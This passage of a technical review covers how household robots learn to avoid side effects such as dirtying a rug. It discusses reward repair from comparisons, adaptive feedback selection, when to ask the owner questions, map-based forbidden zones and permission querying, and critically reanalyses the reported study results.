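Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, found that the timing of a correction helped a robot guess early where the person was steering it, but added little when the robot had to learn precise constraints. The edge of a rug is a precise constraint, so the robot would still have to learn it from where people push the box.

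### Repairing a reward with comparisons

If people's judgements are most reliable as comparisons, a robot can ask for comparisons between whole routes and use them to repair the reward it already has. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, write the repaired reward as

R_new = R_old + g,

where g is a correction that the robot learns. Each question pairs a route from the robot's current policy with one from a reference policy, such as an older program or a simple rule of thumb. The learning method assumes that the probability of a person preferring route A to route B is

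P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B))),

so the larger the difference in total reward, the more predictable the choice.

In the rug room, the old reward is −14 for the detour and −10 for the straight route. If this reward were correct, a person would prefer the detour with a probability of only about 2%. When the person does prefer it, the robot has to adjust g. A correction of −5 for each step over the rug lowers the straight route's reward to −20 and raises the predicted probability of preferring the detour to 99.8%.

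The robot could also account for the person's answer by raising the reward for the detour, but it might then push boxes sideways for no reason. The method therefore favours small corrections on the preferred route and takes reward away from the other one. It also discourages changes wherever the old reward already matches the person's preferences. The robot still cannot tell from one comparison which of the ten steps on the straight route caused the problem, so it needs comparisons between different routes. It also still needs a feature for the rug.

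Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on four simulated problems: traffic control, insulin dosing, pandemic rules and a small gardening world. Some of the faulty rewards resembled those that cause side effects. For example, the one for pandemic rules left out the political downside of lockdowns, and the resulting policy kept strict lockdowns even when few people were infected. Within the number of comparisons allowed, the repaired rewards matched or beat every alternative, including learning a new reward from scratch. After two updates, they were already well ahead on every problem except traffic control. The comparisons came from a program that applied the true reward with some random error, so the results do not show how well the method works given the habits of real people.

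*Residual Reward Models* (2025) also adds a learned correction to an old reward, and includes trials on a real robot. In three sets of object-handling experiments, the robot reached a high success rate faster than with the method the researchers had built on. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues included this approach among the alternatives they tested and found it less effective when the old reward led to very poor behaviour, because the robot then compared one bad route with another. A reference route that somebody already finds tolerable gives the robot a more useful comparison.

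Adding g to the old reward brings back the problem with weighted sums, because nothing limits the delay the robot will accept. But g is a separate term, and in the rug room it is the negative of the penalty function. A robot could therefore leave the old reward unchanged and use g as its second objective, within the slack its owner has set.

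## Letting the robot choose when and how to ask

A robot that learns from feedback can waste a lot of its owner's time. In the 2022 simulations, the robot picked many of its questions at random and used only one feedback format, even when a quick yes or no would have taught it as much as a demonstration. Anand and Saisubramanian developed adaptive feedback selection, a method in which the robot chooses which states to ask about and which format to use. With three colleagues, they tested it on a real robot arm in 2026.

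The robot works in rounds:

1. It sorts the states into groups with similar features.
2. It picks a batch of states to ask about, taking more from groups where its predictions were wrong in the last round.
3. It picks one format for the whole batch, based on its past results with each format, the effort the format takes and the chance of an answer.
4. It asks its questions, adds the answers to its data and retrains the model that predicts penalties.
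5. It starts another round unless it has used up its budget for questions or its predictions already match the answers closely enough.

The model is again a random forest. It classifies each action as causing no damage, mild damage (a penalty of 5) or severe damage (a penalty of 10).

### Choosing what to ask about

The robot groups similar states because damage is usually linked to particular features. In the rug room, it might form one group of states with the box on bare floor and another with the box on the rug. Both groups have equal weight in the first round. After that, a group's weight depends on how far the robot's predictions were from the person's answers.

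To measure this, the robot works out what share of the actions in a state falls into each category. It does so once from the person's answers, which gives the shares p, and once from its own predictions, which gives the shares q. It compares them with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one distribution predicts another:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(l) log( p(l) / q(l) ),

where l runs over the three categories. The divergence is 0 when the shares are equal. The information gain of group k in round t is the average divergence over the set Ω_k of states the robot has just asked about in that group, and the group's weight is its share of the total gain:

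IG(k) = (1/|Ω_k|) Σ D(p_t(s) ‖ q_{t−1}(s)),  W_k = IG(k) / Σ IG(j).

The robot made the predictions q_{t−1} before it received the answers of round t. Predictions from the retrained model would show how well the robot had learned from the answers, but not where it had been wrong.

Suppose the gain is 0.6 for the rug and 0.1 for the bare floor, and the robot can ask about 10 states in the next round. The weights are 0.86 and 0.14. The robot rounds down to 8 states on the rug and 1 on the bare floor, then adds the leftover state to the rug, which has the higher weight. It always asks about at least one state from each group, so it would eventually notice if something on the bare floor mattered.

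The researchers illustrate the comparison with a state that has four actions. The robot predicts that all four are harmless, so its shares are (1, 0, 0). The person rejects one action, and the robot records it as severe damage. The observed shares are now (0.75, 0, 0.25), because the example counts the other three actions as harmless. (The published algorithm instead starts unjudged actions with random labels.) The divergence is

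0.75 log(0.75/1) + 0.25 log(0.25/0),

which is infinite. This is not a rare accident. A new robot predicts that every action is harmless, so the first report of damage always has this effect. If it happens in two groups at once, their weights are infinity divided by infinity, and the robot cannot compute them.

The usual remedy is smoothing, which replaces each zero with a small number. The divergence is about 0.60 nats (natural-logarithm units) for a prediction of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and about 1.17 for (0.998, 0.001, 0.001), so the choice of constant affects how strongly a surprising answer shifts the next questions towards its group. The article gives no value for its example and does not mention smoothing, so anyone who rebuilds the method has to choose the constant.

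Even with smoothing, the shares do not record which action does the damage. If the person objects to pushing the box forward and the robot predicts damage from pushing it left, both sets of shares are (0.75, 0, 0.25) and the divergence is 0. The robot is wrong about two actions, but the divergence gives it no reason to ask again. The earlier preprint by Anand and Saisubramanian compared the labels action by action, which could reveal such an error, but it put severity labels into a formula meant for probabilities.

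The measure also ignores how severe the damage is. An unexpected report of mild damage gives the same divergence as an unexpected report of severe damage, so the robot gives the same priority to asking about a washable mat as to asking about an heirloom carpet.

### Choosing the format

For each format f, the robot needs the probability ψ(f) that its owner will answer and the cost C(f) of an answer in time or effort. An expert can set these numbers, or the owner can rate each format after trying it. The robot also keeps a value V_f for each format:

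V_f = (1/N) Σ D(p_t(s) ‖ q_t(s)),

where N is the number of states in the batch. This time the predictions come from the retrained model. The robot updates V_f only when the owner answers in that format. It then picks the format with the highest score:

f\* = argmax [ ψ(f) / (V_f · C(f)) + √( log t / (n_f + ε) ) ],

where t is the number of the round, n_f is how often the owner has answered in that format, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

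The first term is larger for formats that the owner is likely to answer and that take little effort. Suppose an owner answers 90% of requests for approval and 60% of requests for corrections, and a correction takes three times as much effort as an approval. If V_f is the same for both, the first term is 4.5 times as large for approval. The second term is larger for formats with few answers, so the robot occasionally returns to one it has neglected.

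The formula is puzzling because V_f is in the denominator, so a high value lowers a format's score. Yet the researchers call V_f the information gain of a format and say that the robot favours formats with a high gain. A typesetting error is unlikely, since the preprint and the journal version have the same formula. It makes more sense to read V_f as the mismatch that remains after training, so that a low value means the robot can reproduce the answers it received. In the example, corrections would then win on the first term only if they left less than 1/4.5, or 22%, of the mismatch that approval leaves. Even on this reading, a format can score well because its answers were easy to predict. For example, twenty approvals of pushes over bare floor leave no mismatch but teach the robot almost nothing.

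Two details of the formula would also cause trouble in a home. V_f starts at 0, so the first term is undefined for any format the owner has not yet answered in. Also, n_f counts answers rather than requests, so it stays at 0 for demonstrations if the owner never gives any. With ε = 0.01, the second term alone would then be about 15 for demonstrations in the tenth round, while approval, with a V_f of 0.2 and six answers, would have a total score of about 5. The robot would keep asking for demonstrations until its budget ran out. Counting requests instead would prevent this.

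Anand and Saisubramanian motivate their method with a person who will correct the robot in detail near a fragile vase but wants to give only quick approvals during routine motions. The method cannot fully serve this person because it uses one format for the whole batch, which may include both kinds of state, and assumes that ψ does not depend on the state or the time. They defend this assumption as pragmatic because accurate probabilities for each state would be hard to obtain.

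### Deciding when to stop

The robot stops when it has used up its budget or when the divergence between the answers and the retrained model's predictions is at most a threshold δ in every state. A lower threshold means more thorough learning and more work for the owner. (The published pseudocode would have the robot continue after reaching the threshold, but the rule given here is the intended one, as described in the text.) In simulation, robots that stopped at the threshold did about as well as robots that used a budget of 400, while asking fewer questions.

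This rule tests only whether the robot's predictions match the answers it received, so it can miss wrong answers. If an owner approves everything out of politeness, a new robot already predicts those answers perfectly, so it stops asking and crosses the rug. The researchers acknowledge that biased feedback can mislead the robot and leave correcting such biases to future work.

### What the simulations found

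The journal version tests the method on three simulated problems. Two are the city with the grass and the task in which the robot can wrap its box. In the third, the robot hurries through rooms full of vases and cannot avoid all damage. Breaking a vase counts as mild damage on carpet and severe damage on a hard floor.

The alternatives included always using the format that takes the person the least effort, always using the one most likely to get an answer, and choosing at random which states to ask about. In another, a 2023 method by Ghosal and colleagues, the robot estimates how reliably a person gives each kind of feedback and picks the format likely to teach it the most. Averaged over 100 trials, adaptive selection did about as little damage as the best alternative, or less. As in the 2022 study, the simulated people never chose a harmful action by mistake.

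Part of this advantage came from taking longer routes. Among the vases, the average cost of reaching the goal was 36.0 for a robot that ignored side effects and 52.7 for one that used adaptive selection, an increase of 46%. For a robot with perfect knowledge of the penalties, it was 54.5. The method of Ghosal and colleagues raised the cost by only 4% there and by 11% in the city, but it did more damage because it did not fully learn the difference between mild and severe penalties.

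The size of the increase under adaptive selection is uncertain. The preprint reports a cost of 49.2 in the city and 63.0 among the vases, while the journal version reports 64.8 and 52.7. The figures for the other methods are the same. The researchers revised their algorithm between the two versions, which may explain the differences, but one cost rose and the other fell.

The preprint also tests the more basic question of whether mixing formats helps at all. Corrections alone reduced the damage with few answers in every problem, as they had in 2022. Approval and ranking worked considerably better when combined with corrections than on their own. The best order depended on the problem, with demonstrations working better before corrections for the box and after them for the vases. A designer could hardly have predicted this, which is the best argument for letting the robot adapt. The results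 also suggest that an owner who is willing to supervise could simply give corrections and no other feedback.

Another way to mix formats is to let the person choose. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, describe a person teaching a robot arm to attach a chair leg, first by guiding the arm through the whole task, then by pushing it when the angle is wrong, and finally by ranking several attempts. The robot trains a single reward model on all of this feedback by assuming that whatever the person did was better than slight variations of it. It can also ask for rankings when it is uncertain. Participants in their user study preferred this robot to others that combined several kinds of feedback, and it learned motions closer to what they intended. *The Power of Combined Modalities in Interactive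 Robot Learning*, a 2025 study by Beierling and colleagues that Anand and Saisubramanian cite, emphasized that combining kinds of feedback can improve learning further. These studies don't settle who should choose the format, because the person knows best which one is convenient at the moment but the robot has the record of its own wrong predictions.

### Testing the method on a robot arm

The 2026 study with a real robot arm is the best test so far of whether adaptive selection works with people. The arm had to carry a plush toy and a rigid box to separate bins, past obstacles of different fragility. Hitting a fragile object, such as a glass vase, counted as mild damage with the toy and severe damage with the box. Hitting a sturdy object with the box counted as mild damage. The researchers had shown participants examples of safe and harmful behaviour, so they were teaching the robot a given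 standard rather than their own preferences.

Thirty people aged 18 to 72 took part in sessions of about an hour. They first practised approval, corrections, ranking and demonstrations, with four questions in each format. They watched simulated clips for approval and ranking, and moved the arm by hand for corrections and demonstrations. They then rated how likely they were to answer in each format and how much effort it took, and these ratings set the robot's values of ψ and C.

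Each person then taught the robot under four conditions, in an order that varied between people so that practice and fatigue would affect all conditions about equally. After each condition, the robot carried out what it had learned, and the person rated the workload and the robot's competence. The table gives the averages, with standard errors in brackets. Lower numbers are better for penalty and workload, and higher numbers for competence.

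| How the robot chose its questions | Penalty | Workload (1–7) | Competence (1–9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive choice of states and formats | 3.83 (1.21) | 2.34 (0.12) | 7.04 (0.32) |
| Method of Ghosal and colleagues | 5.00 (0.00) | 2.64 (0.19) | 6.68 (0.32) |
| Adaptive choice of states, demonstrations only | 10.50 (0.37) | 2.56 (0.19) | 5.88 (0.30) |
| Random states, adaptive choice of formats | 11.55 (1.57) | 2.26 (0.15) | 5.88 (0.32) |

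The researchers conclude that adaptive selection reduced damage more than the alternatives did. They report no significance test for the penalties, but the standard errors allow a rough check. The penalty with adaptive selection differed by 6.67 from that of the demonstrations-only robot and by 7.72 from that of the robot with random states. These differences are several times as large as the standard errors, so they are very unlikely to be due to chance.

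The evidence for letting the robot choose among formats is weaker than it looks, because the only fixed-format robot in the study always asked for demonstrations, which had done poorly in the simulations. A robot that always asked for corrections would have been harder to beat.

The adaptive robot's advantage over the method of Ghosal and colleagues could easily be due to chance. The older method has a standard error of 0, so it led to the same penalty, equal to one mild collision, with all 30 people. The uncertainty in the comparison therefore comes entirely from the adaptive robot. The difference is 1.17 with a standard error of 1.21, which gives a p-value of about 0.34 in a paired t-test. The 95% confidence interval runs from the adaptive robot being 1.3 points worse than the older method to 3.6 points better.

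The adaptive robot was also less predictable. Its penalty averaged 3.83 across 30 people, with a standard error of 1.21. Those figures are possible only if at least one person's robot had a penalty of about 15, three times what the older method produced every time. An owner who fears a single bad accident more than a series of small ones might reasonably prefer the older method.

People rated approval the easiest format, with an average workload of 2.11 on a seven-point scale, and demonstrations the hardest, at 2.62. This was the only significant difference between formats (p = 0.026). Corrections, which required people to push the arm by hand, were not significantly harder than approval. All the ratings were low, but each person taught the robot for less than an hour, and answering questions every evening for a month might feel different.

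The researchers also say that adaptive selection lowers the workload. However, workload differed significantly only between the robot with random states and the method of Ghosal and colleagues (p = 0.033), so the full adaptive method had no significant advantage over any other condition. The robot also did the most damage in the condition with the lowest workload, so low workload is a poor basis for an owner to judge a way of asking.

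People rated the adaptive robot as significantly more competent than the two that did the most damage, but not more competent than the one that used the older method. They also trusted the adaptive robot more to act safely after teaching it than before.

The researchers also asked people whether the robot's questions matched their own ideas of which states were important and which formats they liked. On a scale from 1 to 7, the adaptive robot's average ratings were 3.14 for states and 3.79 for formats, and the differences between conditions were not significant. Both ratings are below the neutral midpoint of 4, so people leaned slightly towards disagreement, especially about the states, although the researchers take the ratings as a sign that people found the questions relevant. The low ratings need not count against the method, because the states where a robot's predictions fail are not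 always the ones a person would expect it to find difficult.

### Naming what the robot is unsure about

If people do not see why the robot is asking, it can tell them. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu developed a robot that works out which feature its teacher has neglected and names it. Suppose an owner demonstrates five routes through the rug room. The box always stays the same distance from the wall, but its distance from the rug varies widely. The demonstrations alone cannot show whether the owner does not care about the rug or was concentrating on the wall.

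The robot treats a large variation as a reason to ask. It computes the variance σ²_i of each feature i across the demonstrations, and then the probability of each possible set H of neglected features:

P(H | σ²) ∝ P(H) Π P(σ²_i | o_i),

where o_i is 0 if feature i is in H and 1 if it is not. To find out how much a feature normally varies when someone attends to it and when nobody does, the robot simulates many trajectories with different goals. A language model first removes features that are irrelevant to the task, because these vary widely too. The robot then says, for example, that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the rug, and asks for new demonstrations with that in mind. When it learns from them, it gives the named feature more weight than the others.

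Merker and colleagues tested the last part of this procedure with 12 people and a real robot arm that carried a mug past a laptop and a person. The robot asked for more demonstrations without comment, showed what it had learned so far before asking, or named the neglected feature. It always named the right one, so the study did not test whether the robot could detect which feature had been neglected.

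When the robot named the feature, the new demonstrations improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a normalised scale. In the other two conditions, they made it slightly worse, by 0.018 and 0.016. Without the extra weight, the reward got worse even when the robot named the feature, by 0.017. When the researchers applied the same weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. But such weighting is justified only if the robot has told people what to attend to, because people who had only watched its current behaviour often misjudged which feature it was missing.

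Naming the feature did not significantly reduce the workload, since people still had to guide the arm through the same motion. Five people preferred this explanation, five preferred the display of the robot's behaviour and two preferred the request without comment. One participant who liked the display said it was easier to fix an existing path than to start again. A household robot could combine the two by showing its planned route and saying that it is unsure about the rug.

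### When a question is worth the interruption

Adaptive selection assumes that the owner has agreed to answer up to a certain number of questions. In daily use, the robot also has to judge whether a question justifies interrupting someone. In 2010, Sattar and Dudek proposed that a robot should ask for confirmation before carrying out a command if uncertainty is high, risk is large, or moderate uncertainty comes with substantial risk.

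More recent studies of what people want also emphasise risk. In *REX*, Lee, Praveena and Mutlu (2024) explored how a robot should handle problems with a user's request, such as an instruction that leads to an unsafe result. Participants wanted the robot to inform and involve them when it detected a safety risk, and expected it to proceed alone when the consequences were minor. In *If It's Safe, Don't Ask*, Leusmann, Schömbs and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that robots can reduce frustration by involving users when a behaviour is risky and not asking when it is safe.

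For example, suppose the owner considers an interruption as bad as a penalty of 1, mild damage as bad as 5 and severe damage as bad as 10. If the robot estimates a 10% chance that a push will do mild damage, the expected penalty is 0.5 and it should carry on. If it estimates a 20% chance of severe damage, the expected penalty is 2 and it should ask. The answer will also help on later runs, so asking is more useful on a route the robot takes every day than on one it will take once.

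How much an interruption bothers someone changes over time, though. *User-Aware Collaborative Learning in Human-Robot Interactions* (Gucsi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) models a person's frustration from the robot's recent interactions with them. The robot learns as much as it can about the person's preferences while keeping the frustration it causes within a limit. Gucsi and colleagues tested this in simulation and in a user study with a TIAGo robot. But in adaptive feedback selection, C(f) is the same for the first question of the evening and the tenth. Raising it after each question and letting it fall again over time would be a simple improvement.

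A rule based on risk alone has a more serious weakness. The robot must already know which actions are risky, but a newly delivered robot assumes that none are. If it asked only about actions with a high predicted penalty, it would never ask about the rug. Sattar and Dudek's rule avoids this because high uncertainty alone is enough to make the robot ask, provided that it treats actions nobody has judged as uncertain rather than safe. It would then ask many questions in its first days and fewer later, when it would mostly ask before doing something that may cause serious damage. An owner who already knows that the rug is off limits can avoid some of the early questions by telling the robot at the start.

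## Marking areas the robot must not enter

An owner who wants to keep the robot off a rug can mark the rug on the robot's map. The planner then treats it like a wall, so the robot does not have to learn to avoid it. The robot usually cannot mark such areas itself. Sprute (2020) explains in *Interactive Restriction of a Mobile Robot's Workspace* that a robot's sensors may not register toy blocks and pets' water dishes as obstacles because they are so flat and light, and that whether a robot may cross a carpet depends on what the owner wants.

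### How a border changes the route

Many mobile robots navigate with an occupancy grid map. It divides the floor into small square cells, 2.5 cm wide in Sprute's experiments, and stores for each cell the probability that something occupies it. Sprute adds forbidden areas to this map as "virtual borders". A virtual border consists of a line or outline, a point that shows which side of it the user means, and an occupancy value δ for that side, normally 1. The software then works in four steps:

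1. It draws the line into the map. If the line is open, the software extends both ends to the edge of the map, so a single stroke across a doorway closes off a room.
2. It starts from the user's point and finds every cell that it can reach without crossing the line or a wall.
3. It sets these cells to δ and leaves all others as they were.
4. The robot's planner looks for the cheapest route on the new map.

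In the rug room, the owner outlines the rug and picks a point inside it. This blocks cells on the straight route, so the robot takes the 14-step detour. *Virtual Borders* (Sprute, Tönnies and König, 2017) showed the same change with a real carpet. The robot's planned route went straight across the carpet before it was marked and around its edge afterwards.

Blocking the rug prevents the same pushes as the algorithm for computing slack does, but it doesn't limit the delay. The robot would take a 100-step route if that were the only way around the rug. If carpet covered the whole floor, the planner would find no route and the box would stay where it is, whereas a robot with a penalty function and a finite slack would deliver the box and leave some dirt on the carpet.

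The owner draws one outline instead of supplying penalties or the hundreds of answers that robots needed in the feedback simulations. The robot needs only its own position, not a feature for the type of floor. A forbidden area therefore works even when the robot cannot tell a rug from bare boards, which is the case where feedback fails.

The map does not record why an area is off limits, so the robot must avoid a washable mat as strictly as an heirloom carpet. A new rug in the next room is unprotected until somebody marks it too. The robot also has to go around the rug on its way back, when it no longer has the box and would leave no dirt.

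Intermediate values could restore some of the information about severity. Sprute suggests that a δ of 0.75 might mean the robot should avoid an area unless it has to cross it. Chae, Seo and colleagues (2026) built a graded version for warehouse robots in *Natural-Language to Nav2*. A zone can have any cost from 0 to 252, and a cost of 254 makes it impassable. These costs work like the weights in a weighted sum, so the owner again has to decide how many extra steps the robot should take to avoid dirtying a rug.

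### Ways of marking an area

The usual method for home robots is to draw the area on the map in a phone or tablet app. Some vacuum cleaners can also detect magnetic strips on the floor, and robotic mowers detect a wire around the lawn. Strips and wires need no map, but Sprute rejects them for the home because people do not want extra hardware on their floors. (A solid barrier is a different tool, since it changes the room and not the map.)

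The user can draw the border on the floor with a laser pointer. In *This Far, No Further* (Sprute, Tönnies and König, 2017), the robot follows the spot of light along the edge of the area and records its own path as the border. The user can also mark the area in augmented reality, using a tablet that shows the robot's map over the live camera picture. The user walks along the edge of the area, points the tablet at each corner and presses a button to add it.

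In *Virtual Borders*, 15 people with little knowledge of robots marked a carpet of 2 by 1.25 metres in three ways. This took them an average of 40 seconds with augmented reality, 112 seconds with a laser pointer, and 129 seconds when they led the robot along the edge by holding printed markers in front of its camera. The three methods were about equally accurate, with a Jaccard index between 65% and 69%. This index is the area that the drawn region and the correct region share, divided by the total area that the two cover.

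That study did not include drawing on a map, the baseline that a new method would have to beat. Sprute's thesis added it in several experiments. In the first, 25 people marked a carpet with each method and rated the methods on five-point scales. In the second, held in a lab furnished like a home, 15 people used the map and augmented reality and another 15 used the laser pointer. Both groups had to close off a private room, protect a carpet, and confine a vacuum cleaner to a dirty corner. In the third, one person marked ten areas of different sizes, five times with each method.

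| | Drawing on a map | Laser pointer | Augmented reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who preferred it, out of 25 (several choices allowed) | 3 | 9 | 25 |
| Overall satisfaction (1–5) | 3.44 | 3.72 | 4.88 |
| Rating of the feedback (1–5) | 2.92 | 3.56 | 4.52 |
| Successful attempts, out of 45 | 41 | 41 | 44 |
| Accuracy for the carpet | 57% | 77% | 74% |
| Extra time per metre of border (one person) | 0.1 s | 9.2 s | 2.9 s |

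The map made it hard to mark areas accurately. It showed walls and furniture but not the carpet, so people had to guess where the carpet would be. One participant became completely disoriented and could not mark the area correctly. With augmented reality, people saw the carpet and the border in the same picture. They rated this method significantly higher than the map on all five aspects of user experience, though they found all three methods about equally easy to learn.

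The laser pointer was significantly more accurate than the map for the carpet and the dirty corner, but it was too slow. It exceeded Sprute's limit of 60 seconds in all three tasks, while the other two methods took less than 30 seconds. The robot's camera has to see the spot of light, so the user had to lead the robot to the area and then around it, at no more than 0.2 metres per second. At that speed, the 5.4 metres to the private room would take 27 seconds. The robot could also give feedback only with coloured lights and beeps, which do not show where the border is. The laser pointer's ratings for user experience were not significantly better than the map's, although three times as many people chose it as a preferred method.

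Three cameras on the ceiling removed part of this handicap by letting the user draw with the laser pointer before the robot arrived. A screen on a table showed the result. People also changed modes by speaking, though a hidden operator carried out the spoken commands. The tasks took less than half as long as with the laser pointer alone, and accuracy for the carpet rose to 85%. But they still took longer than with augmented reality, which needs no ceiling cameras.

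The evidence for preferring augmented reality to the map is good but incomplete. Sprute had no open-source version of a commercial app to test and used a simple graphics editor instead, so a well-designed app might do better. The difference in successful attempts was only three out of 45. The timings also exclude installation, when somebody has to align the tablet's map with the robot's by hand, a step that Sprute and colleagues consider unsuitable for non-experts. Their tablet had a special depth camera, but they expected that ordinary phones could do the same job.

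Sketching on a photograph might be quick and still let users see the rug. In *AnyUser* (2026), people instructed a household robot by drawing arrows and rectangles on a camera image. Average times in four groups of users ranged from 50 to 68 seconds. People used these sketches to show the robot where to go and what to work on, so the study does not show how accurately they would outline a forbidden area.

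In most of the failed attempts in Sprute's second experiment, people drew the border correctly but then picked the wrong side of it. This happened especially with the dirty corner, where they blocked the area that the robot was supposed to clean. In the rug room, the same mistake would forbid the whole floor except the rug. Most people noticed their mistake, but only after the experiment.

Sprute also tried to extend an owner's markings to similar areas. After an owner has marked several carpets, software uses the ceiling cameras to find others and suggests borders for them. It can do the same for water dishes and children's play corners. In a test on images, it found 93.5% of the areas it should have found, and about one suggestion in ten was wrong. Twenty people then tried it in the lab. They completed every task and took about 2 seconds to accept a suggestion, whatever the length of the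 border. An owner still has to approve each border, so a wrong suggestion wastes only a moment. The system does not help with private rooms, because they have no typical appearance.

### Whether people trust the border

A border on a map is invisible in the room, so the owner has to trust that the robot will keep out. In *Effects of Interfaces on Human-Robot Trust*, Hudspeth, Balali and colleagues (2021) studied this trust with 30 people at a US college, 24 of them students. Each person marked a four-cornered region in three ways: by placing plastic cones on the floor, by clicking on a map, and by placing virtual cones through a phone.

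For each method, half the people also received a confirmation. To confirm a region marked with cones, the robot drove around the room for about 12 seconds and avoided the region. The map shaded the region red, and the phone showed a virtual fence around it. At the end, everyone marked one more region with whatever method and confirmation they liked.

| | Cones | Map | Augmented reality |
|---|---|---|---|
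| Preferred it | 17% | 23% | 60% |
| Found it extremely easy to use | 73% | 23% | 53% |
| Found it extremely useful | 40% | 43% | 57% |

Ease of use did not fully explain people's preferences. Hudspeth and colleagues suggest that people liked the phone because it combined a familiar touch screen with the advantages of working in the real room, or just because they found it cool. The novelty may wear off, and the study covers only a first encounter.

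To confirm the marked region, 73% preferred to watch the robot drive around it, 23% chose the virtual fence and 3% the shaded map. The most common combination, chosen by 40%, was to mark the region by phone and then watch the robot, so many people wanted the confirmation to take a different form from the marking. This makes sense because a shaded map confirms only that the software has stored the region, while a drive also tests whether the robot can locate itself correctly and plan around the border.

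Besides recording what people said about trust, the researchers observed what they did with breakable things. In one task, people placed a wobbly table with a fragile object on it inside a region. In another, they distributed two fragile and two sturdy objects between a table near the border and one farther in. In the last, they drew a region around a table themselves. Someone who doesn't trust the robot will leave a wider margin, by placing the table farther from the border or drawing a larger region. The measure seems to reflect real caution, since people put the sturdy objects on the table near the border about half the time and the fragile ones about a quarter of the time.

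By these measures, people trusted the map least. They marked regions of 1.9 square metres on the map, compared with 1.2 square metres using cones or the phone. Imprecise clicking probably doesn't explain the difference, because in a pilot test all three methods produced regions of nearly the same size when people tried to mark the same area.

After watching the robot drive round the cones as confirmation, people rated their trust higher, at 4.5 out of 5 instead of 4.1. Yet they showed less trust than people who had seen nothing on six of the eleven indirect measures, and more trust on only one. For instance, they left 34 cm between the table and the border of their own region instead of 24 cm. The shaded map also lowered trust on six indirect measures, while the virtual fence lowered it on only two and raised it on five.

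Hudspeth and colleagues suggest that people expect more of a robot than it can do, and unconsciously lower their expectations when they see it in action. This could explain the effect of the drive but not that of the red patch, which shows nothing about the robot's abilities. Lower trust isn't necessarily bad, since an owner who becomes more careful after watching the robot may leave a wider margin, which protects the table if the border is slightly out of place.

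The study is too small to settle the matter. In each task, only five people used each method with confirmation and five used it without. If just one person had put the table half a metre farther in, that would account for the whole difference between 24 and 34 cm. The researchers made dozens of comparisons and report only two with a p-value below 0.05, about what chance alone might produce.

The preferences are more reliable because they come from all 30 people. The 95% confidence interval is about 42% to 75% for augmented reality and 56% to 86% for watching the robot. The map and the cones differ by only two people, so their order could easily change in another group. Most participants were between 18 and 24, and none owned the furniture or the robot, so the results may not hold for older people in their own homes.

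The cones worked in this study because the researchers told people that the robot knew where the cones were. A robot could also recognise cones with its camera. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) includes a rule that warning objects mark the edge of a prohibited area if they form a line, a curve or a ring, but not if they are scattered. With such a rule, an owner could close off an area without editing a map, though a child who scattered the cones could open it again.

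### Misplaced borders and moved rugs

An outline with 74% accuracy may protect the whole carpet or leave part of it exposed. If the outline is 12.5 cm too large on every side of Sprute's carpet, the overlap is 74% and the whole carpet is safe. An outline of the right size that is shifted 30 cm along the carpet has the same overlap, but it leaves a strip 30 cm wide unprotected.

In the rug room, an outline drawn one unit too far to one side leaves a strip open along one edge of the rug. The planner finds a 12-step route along that edge, with two steps on the rug, so the robot is delayed and still dirties the rug. If the outline is one unit too wide on both sides, the robot takes 16 steps and the rug stays clean. It is therefore better to draw the area too large than too small, as long as a route remains.

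Even a perfectly drawn border can end up in the wrong place on the map. Sprute and colleagues found errors in the estimated positions of the robot and the tablet. They also found that all their augmented-reality borders were rotated by the same amount, because they had not aligned the two maps exactly. A rotation shifts a border more the farther it is from the centre of rotation. An error of two degrees shifts it by 10 cm at three metres and by 21 cm at six. Practice does not reduce this kind of error, but correcting the alignment removes it from every border at once.

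The robot may also cross a border that is in the right place. Many robots use one planner for the whole route and a second to dodge obstacles. In Chae and colleagues' system, only the first planner accounts for forbidden areas, so the robot could still cut across a corner of the rug when it swerves around a person. An owner who wants to rule this out needs a robot that applies the border in both planners.

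Some areas need protection only for a while, such as a rug that is still wet from cleaning. With Sprute's methods, the owner has to add a border and later remember to delete it. Chae and colleagues let an operator close a named zone for a set time with a command in plain English, after which the zone reopens automatically. A language model translates the command into settings for the map. The researchers wrote 150 test commands, and the four models they tested each translated between 107 and 142 of them correctly. The system rejected many of the faulty translations but accepted 40 across the four models, and six of those left out a closure or a rule about keeping away from people. When a closure is missing, the operator believes the zone is closed, but the robot can still drive through it. Displaying the closed zones on the map would reveal the omission.

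When somebody moves the rug, the border stays where it was. The robot then detours around bare floor and may drag the box across the rug. Moved furniture can also make the map unreliable. *One Scan is Enough* (2026) describes a robot that navigates with a scan of the room, which a person has to repeat when the layout changes substantially. It proposes that a future robot could detect differences between the scan and its surroundings and update the scan itself. Sprute also leaves borders that follow a moved object to future work. Until then, the suggestions from the ceiling cameras could help an owner mark the rug again, but the owner would still have to delete the old border.

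A robot that recognises a forbidden object does not depend on an old outline of it. In a demonstration in *Vision-Aided Online A\* Path Planning for Efficient and Safe Navigation* (2025), a wheeled robot reached three goals while avoiding furniture, a walking person, things such as cups and books, and a red zone that the user had forbidden. If the user forbids all cups, the robot can avoid a cup wherever it stands, provided that its camera recognises it.

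## Stating rules and forbidding particular actions

A border on a map protects a place, but an owner may also object to changes that can happen anywhere. A robot can let the cat out by leaving a door open, or break something fragile by pushing a box aside. The owner can forbid such actions one by one, but will probably forget some. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) instead have the robot change nothing in the house unless it knows that the owner permits the change.

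### Asking before changing anything

The robot describes the house with features, such as the position of a vase or the cleanliness of a rug. It may change free features, such as its own position, and must never change locked ones. If the owner has not said whether a feature is free or locked, the robot treats it as locked. It then looks for the policy that maximises

Σ x(s, a) R(s, a), with x(s, a) = 0 in every state s where a locked or unknown feature has changed.

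Here x(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times that the robot takes action a in state s. Further constraints keep these numbers consistent with the transition function.

In the rug room, this robot takes the 14-step detour on its first day, before anyone has given it feedback. It plans as if every doubtful action were disabled, much like the algorithm that computes slack, but with no limit on the delay. It may also find no route at all, because the condition rules out even opening a door and closing it again. (An extension lets the owner permit a change that the robot undoes before it finishes.)

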